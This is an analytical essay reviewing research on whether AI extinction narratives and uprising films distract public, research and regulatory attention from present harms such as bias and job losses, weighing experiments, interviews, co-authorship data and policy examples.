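*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, with 10,800 people recruited online in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

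Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on how people saw immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

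| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first test | Change in the June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

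The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance.

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. Only the May sample included British participants, so an effect in Britain remains possible. In June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms.

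These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about everything else. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because participants could rate every risk highly. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force people to choose, but based their conclusion on the ratings. The control group had presumably already been exposed to stories like *The Terminator*, a problem that also affected the survey experiment on the phrase "killer robots". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

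Warnings of extinction can't take much attention from other harms if they barely hold people's attention themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

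The method gives only relative scores, so the extinction messages could have had some effect despite coming last. The researchers also want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and they were looking for messages that would help, not testing the distraction claim. But their data on online searches are consistent with the extinction messages' low ranking. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the widely reported extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.

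Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films may even reduce concern about the danger they depict. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people picture losing control of AI, but may also make it seem to belong with superhero villains rather than in a serious policy debate.

### An imagination gap

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied fiction more directly. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

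The interviewers asked separately what students could imagine and what they expected to happen. For a very bad future, many described a war against robots, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" For a good future, most described a slightly more convenient present, with robots to cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference between the good and bad futures an "imagination gap". But most students thought the disasters were exaggerated or 100 to 200 years away.

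A detailed picture of a good future was more clearly missing from these interviews than awareness of any other harm. Vicsek and Pinter argue that students focused on dramatic, remote dangers and said less about nearer ones, such as biased algorithms and job losses, especially in the first round. But the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years and about the worst future the students could imagine, which invites an answer like *The Matrix*.

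The second group talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Many of them had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and press coverage had also changed. The films were as famous as before, so a lack of experience with AI is at least as good an explanation as fiction for why the first group said less about these harms.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real problem because it resembles a science fiction plot. A few of their students reacted against the negativity of science fiction films and became more positive about AI.

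### Expert concerns without a story

Uprising stories might also crowd out other stories, leaving people with no familiar plot for harms that experts consider important. Chris Noessel, who runs a blog about interfaces in science fiction, looked for such gaps in a series of posts called *Untold AI* (2018). He listed nearly 120 films, television series and episodes involving AI, from *Metropolis* (1927) to releases from 2017. For each one, he recorded one or more "takeaways" about what it implied people should do about AI now.

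He ended up with 35 takeaways, which *Untold AI* ranks by how often they appear. The most common was that AI will be a useful servant, and the second was that evil people will use AI for evil. AI that seeks to subjugate people came third, and AI that seeks to eliminate them came fourteenth. By this count, the servant archetype is more common on screen than the uprising archetype, though people may remember the uprisings better.

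Noessel then read a handful of manifestos from groups concerned with the future of AI and reduced them to a list of imperatives. He matched each takeaway to any imperative it illustrated. A film in which AI subjugates people, for example, matched the imperative to align an AI's goals with human ones. Twenty-two imperatives had at least one matching story and 27 had none. The table lists examples of both.

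| Some concerns with a matching story | Some concerns with no matching story |
|---|---|
| Being able to correct an AI or switch it off | Explaining an AI's decisions, especially in court |
| Aligning an AI's goals with human ones | Letting people appeal to a human |
| Keeping AI free from bias | Managing the effect on jobs |
| Protecting privacy by law | Deciding who is liable for harm |
| Banning autonomous weapons | Keeping criminal justice fair |

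Screen fiction therefore included stories about bias and privacy as well as machine revolts. Noessel thinks film-makers avoid some of the other subjects because they are hard to dramatise. Building a system carefully, for instance, is slow and repetitive.

Some takeaways matched none of the experts' concerns, including AI that is born evil and machines that become conscious by accident. *Untold AI* also puts AI citizenship in this group, on the grounds that general AI was a long way off. The European Parliament had raised the idea of "electronic persons" a year earlier.

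Noessel did the coding himself and describes it as more of a craft than a science. He gave a long-running series the same weight as a single film, and counted five *Terminator* films separately. Another viewer might say that *WALL-E*, in which machines do all the work and people sit idle, is partly about jobs.

Even if the coding is right, a lack of stories about a concern is weak evidence that people overlook it. Noessel took the 27 unmatched concerns from manifestos, so someone had noticed each one without help from a film.

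Experts tend to worry more about how uprising stories affect the public. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with scholars who said that popular narratives distract the public from what AI can currently do. One pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. The warning is sensible, but the scholars were giving their opinions and did not measure public attention.

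Stories can also make people notice more harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants named possible harms of medical AI. In the control group, 79 per cent of answers fell into just three categories: damage to health, loss of a service and violations of privacy. A second group worked with speculative stories, and a third also discussed them interactively.

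The researchers sorted the answers into 17 categories and calculated their Shannon entropy, which rises when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. The entropy was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for stories alone and 3.7 for stories with discussion. Answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 categories would give the same scores. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

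Some of the increase probably came from the discussion rather than the stories, and people who list more harms will usually cover more categories. But the experiment suggests that a story's subject matters. A story set in a hospital can help people think about a hospital in a way that a film about a robot war may not.

### A divided research field

Researchers who study the harms of AI often describe themselves as working on either safety or ethics. Safety research deals with problems such as deceptive models and loss of control, and ethics research with issues such as bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two groups are. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442. Of those, 2,874 were purely about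 safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both.

They then mapped co-authorships, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the researchers who worked on only one side had picked co-authors from among themselves at random. However, 51 per cent of the authors on the map had a mixed record, so the field is less divided than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

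Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between safety and ethics are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with the divide, and probably arises because a few AI researchers have a great many co-authors.

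Another comparison better supports a divide. Chains of up to five co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random.

Two fields can work separately without either displacing the other. The study counted nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, which gives no sign that safety research had displaced ethics research by 2025. However, the choice of sources affects this balance, because two of the twelve conferences specialise largely in ethics and the study left out company reports, which contain a lot of safety research.

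Roytburg and Miller suggest that the argument over distraction helps keep safety and ethics researchers apart, but they did not test this or examine what anyone had read or watched. Differences in training and method could also produce the pattern, since safety researchers often attack a model to make it fail, while ethics researchers audit how a system treats people. To detect crowding out, researchers would need to track grants and jobs and learn what people would have worked on if safety had attracted less money.

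### What regulators choose to address

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step. The argument's supporters say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and helps companies steer discussion towards the future. They say it also leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They conclude that this talk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

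Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of these steps. They think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and that executives already had the money and power to dominate debates. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these examples.

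The examples refute the claim that politicians ignored current harms. The weaker claim, that warnings about extinction crowded out some attention to those harms, could be true even if that attention was growing. Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings on biased software one year and 25 the next. If it would have held 35 without the warnings, they crowded out ten. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

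*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the visions of the future behind different policies. It analyses one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
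| Expected future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity | Technology brings abundance | AI deepens existing inequality |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities AI affects |
| What they should do | Build an international "off switch" | Remove barriers to growth | Redirect research, and refuse to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt their remedy, and that this narrows the options governments consider. They see similar confidence in actual policies. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and Biden's order set a threshold based on training computing power, which they say reduces risk to a matter of scale. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as proof that existential risk had not pushed out other concerns. The order is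 long, and both points can be true of it. Britain's AI Security Institute also works on both catastrophic risks and harms such as bias.

The comparison covers only one text from each camp, and a policy can resemble a manifesto without being based on it. Officials may have chosen a computing threshold because it is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such visions reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

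Their reading of Andreessen's manifesto also suggests that uprising stories don't always favour people who warn about extinction. Andreessen dismisses critics of technology, including those concerned with inequality and ethics, by associating them with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Used this way, the uprising story could weaken the case for regulating current harms without making anyone more afraid of a revolt.

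The opposite worry, found in a legal argument about science fiction, is that such stories lead to too much regulation. According to this argument, decades of films about murderous machines have encouraged audiences to see AI negatively, so lawmakers should allow for this bias before pausing advanced AI or requiring developers to get a licence. A pause might be hard to lift because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and licences could slow innovation and make companies less competitive.

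Those costs matter whether or not films have shaped people's views. But the claim of bias needs evidence that films changed what lawmakers did, and general evidence about audiences doesn't show that. Governments also license medicines and airlines, which have no similar tradition of uprising films. In California, Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill partly because he feared it would hinder innovation, so any bias from science fiction wasn't strong enough to make the bill law.

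### The missing measure

Nobody seems to have measured how a lab's budget or a regulator's agenda changes when a story about AI spreads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

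A useful study would need records from before the uprising story spread. A lab's records would show how many staff and how much money it assigned to each kind of harm, and a regulator's would cover hearings, investigations and enforcement. Researchers could then check whether work on other harms fell below its earlier trend, and whether the same happened at organisations the story had barely reached.

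A film's release would be a good event to study because studios usually set the date months ahead. If attention to other harms changed suddenly in the following weeks, the change would be less likely to have the same cause as the film. But real events can still coincide with a release, as news of the 414s hacking group did with *WarGames*. The best-known stories, such as *The Terminator*, came out too long ago for a useful comparison with attention before their release.

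The labs could supply some of the missing figures. OpenAI's published list of the dangers it tracks does not include how many people work on each one, or on harms that are not on the list.
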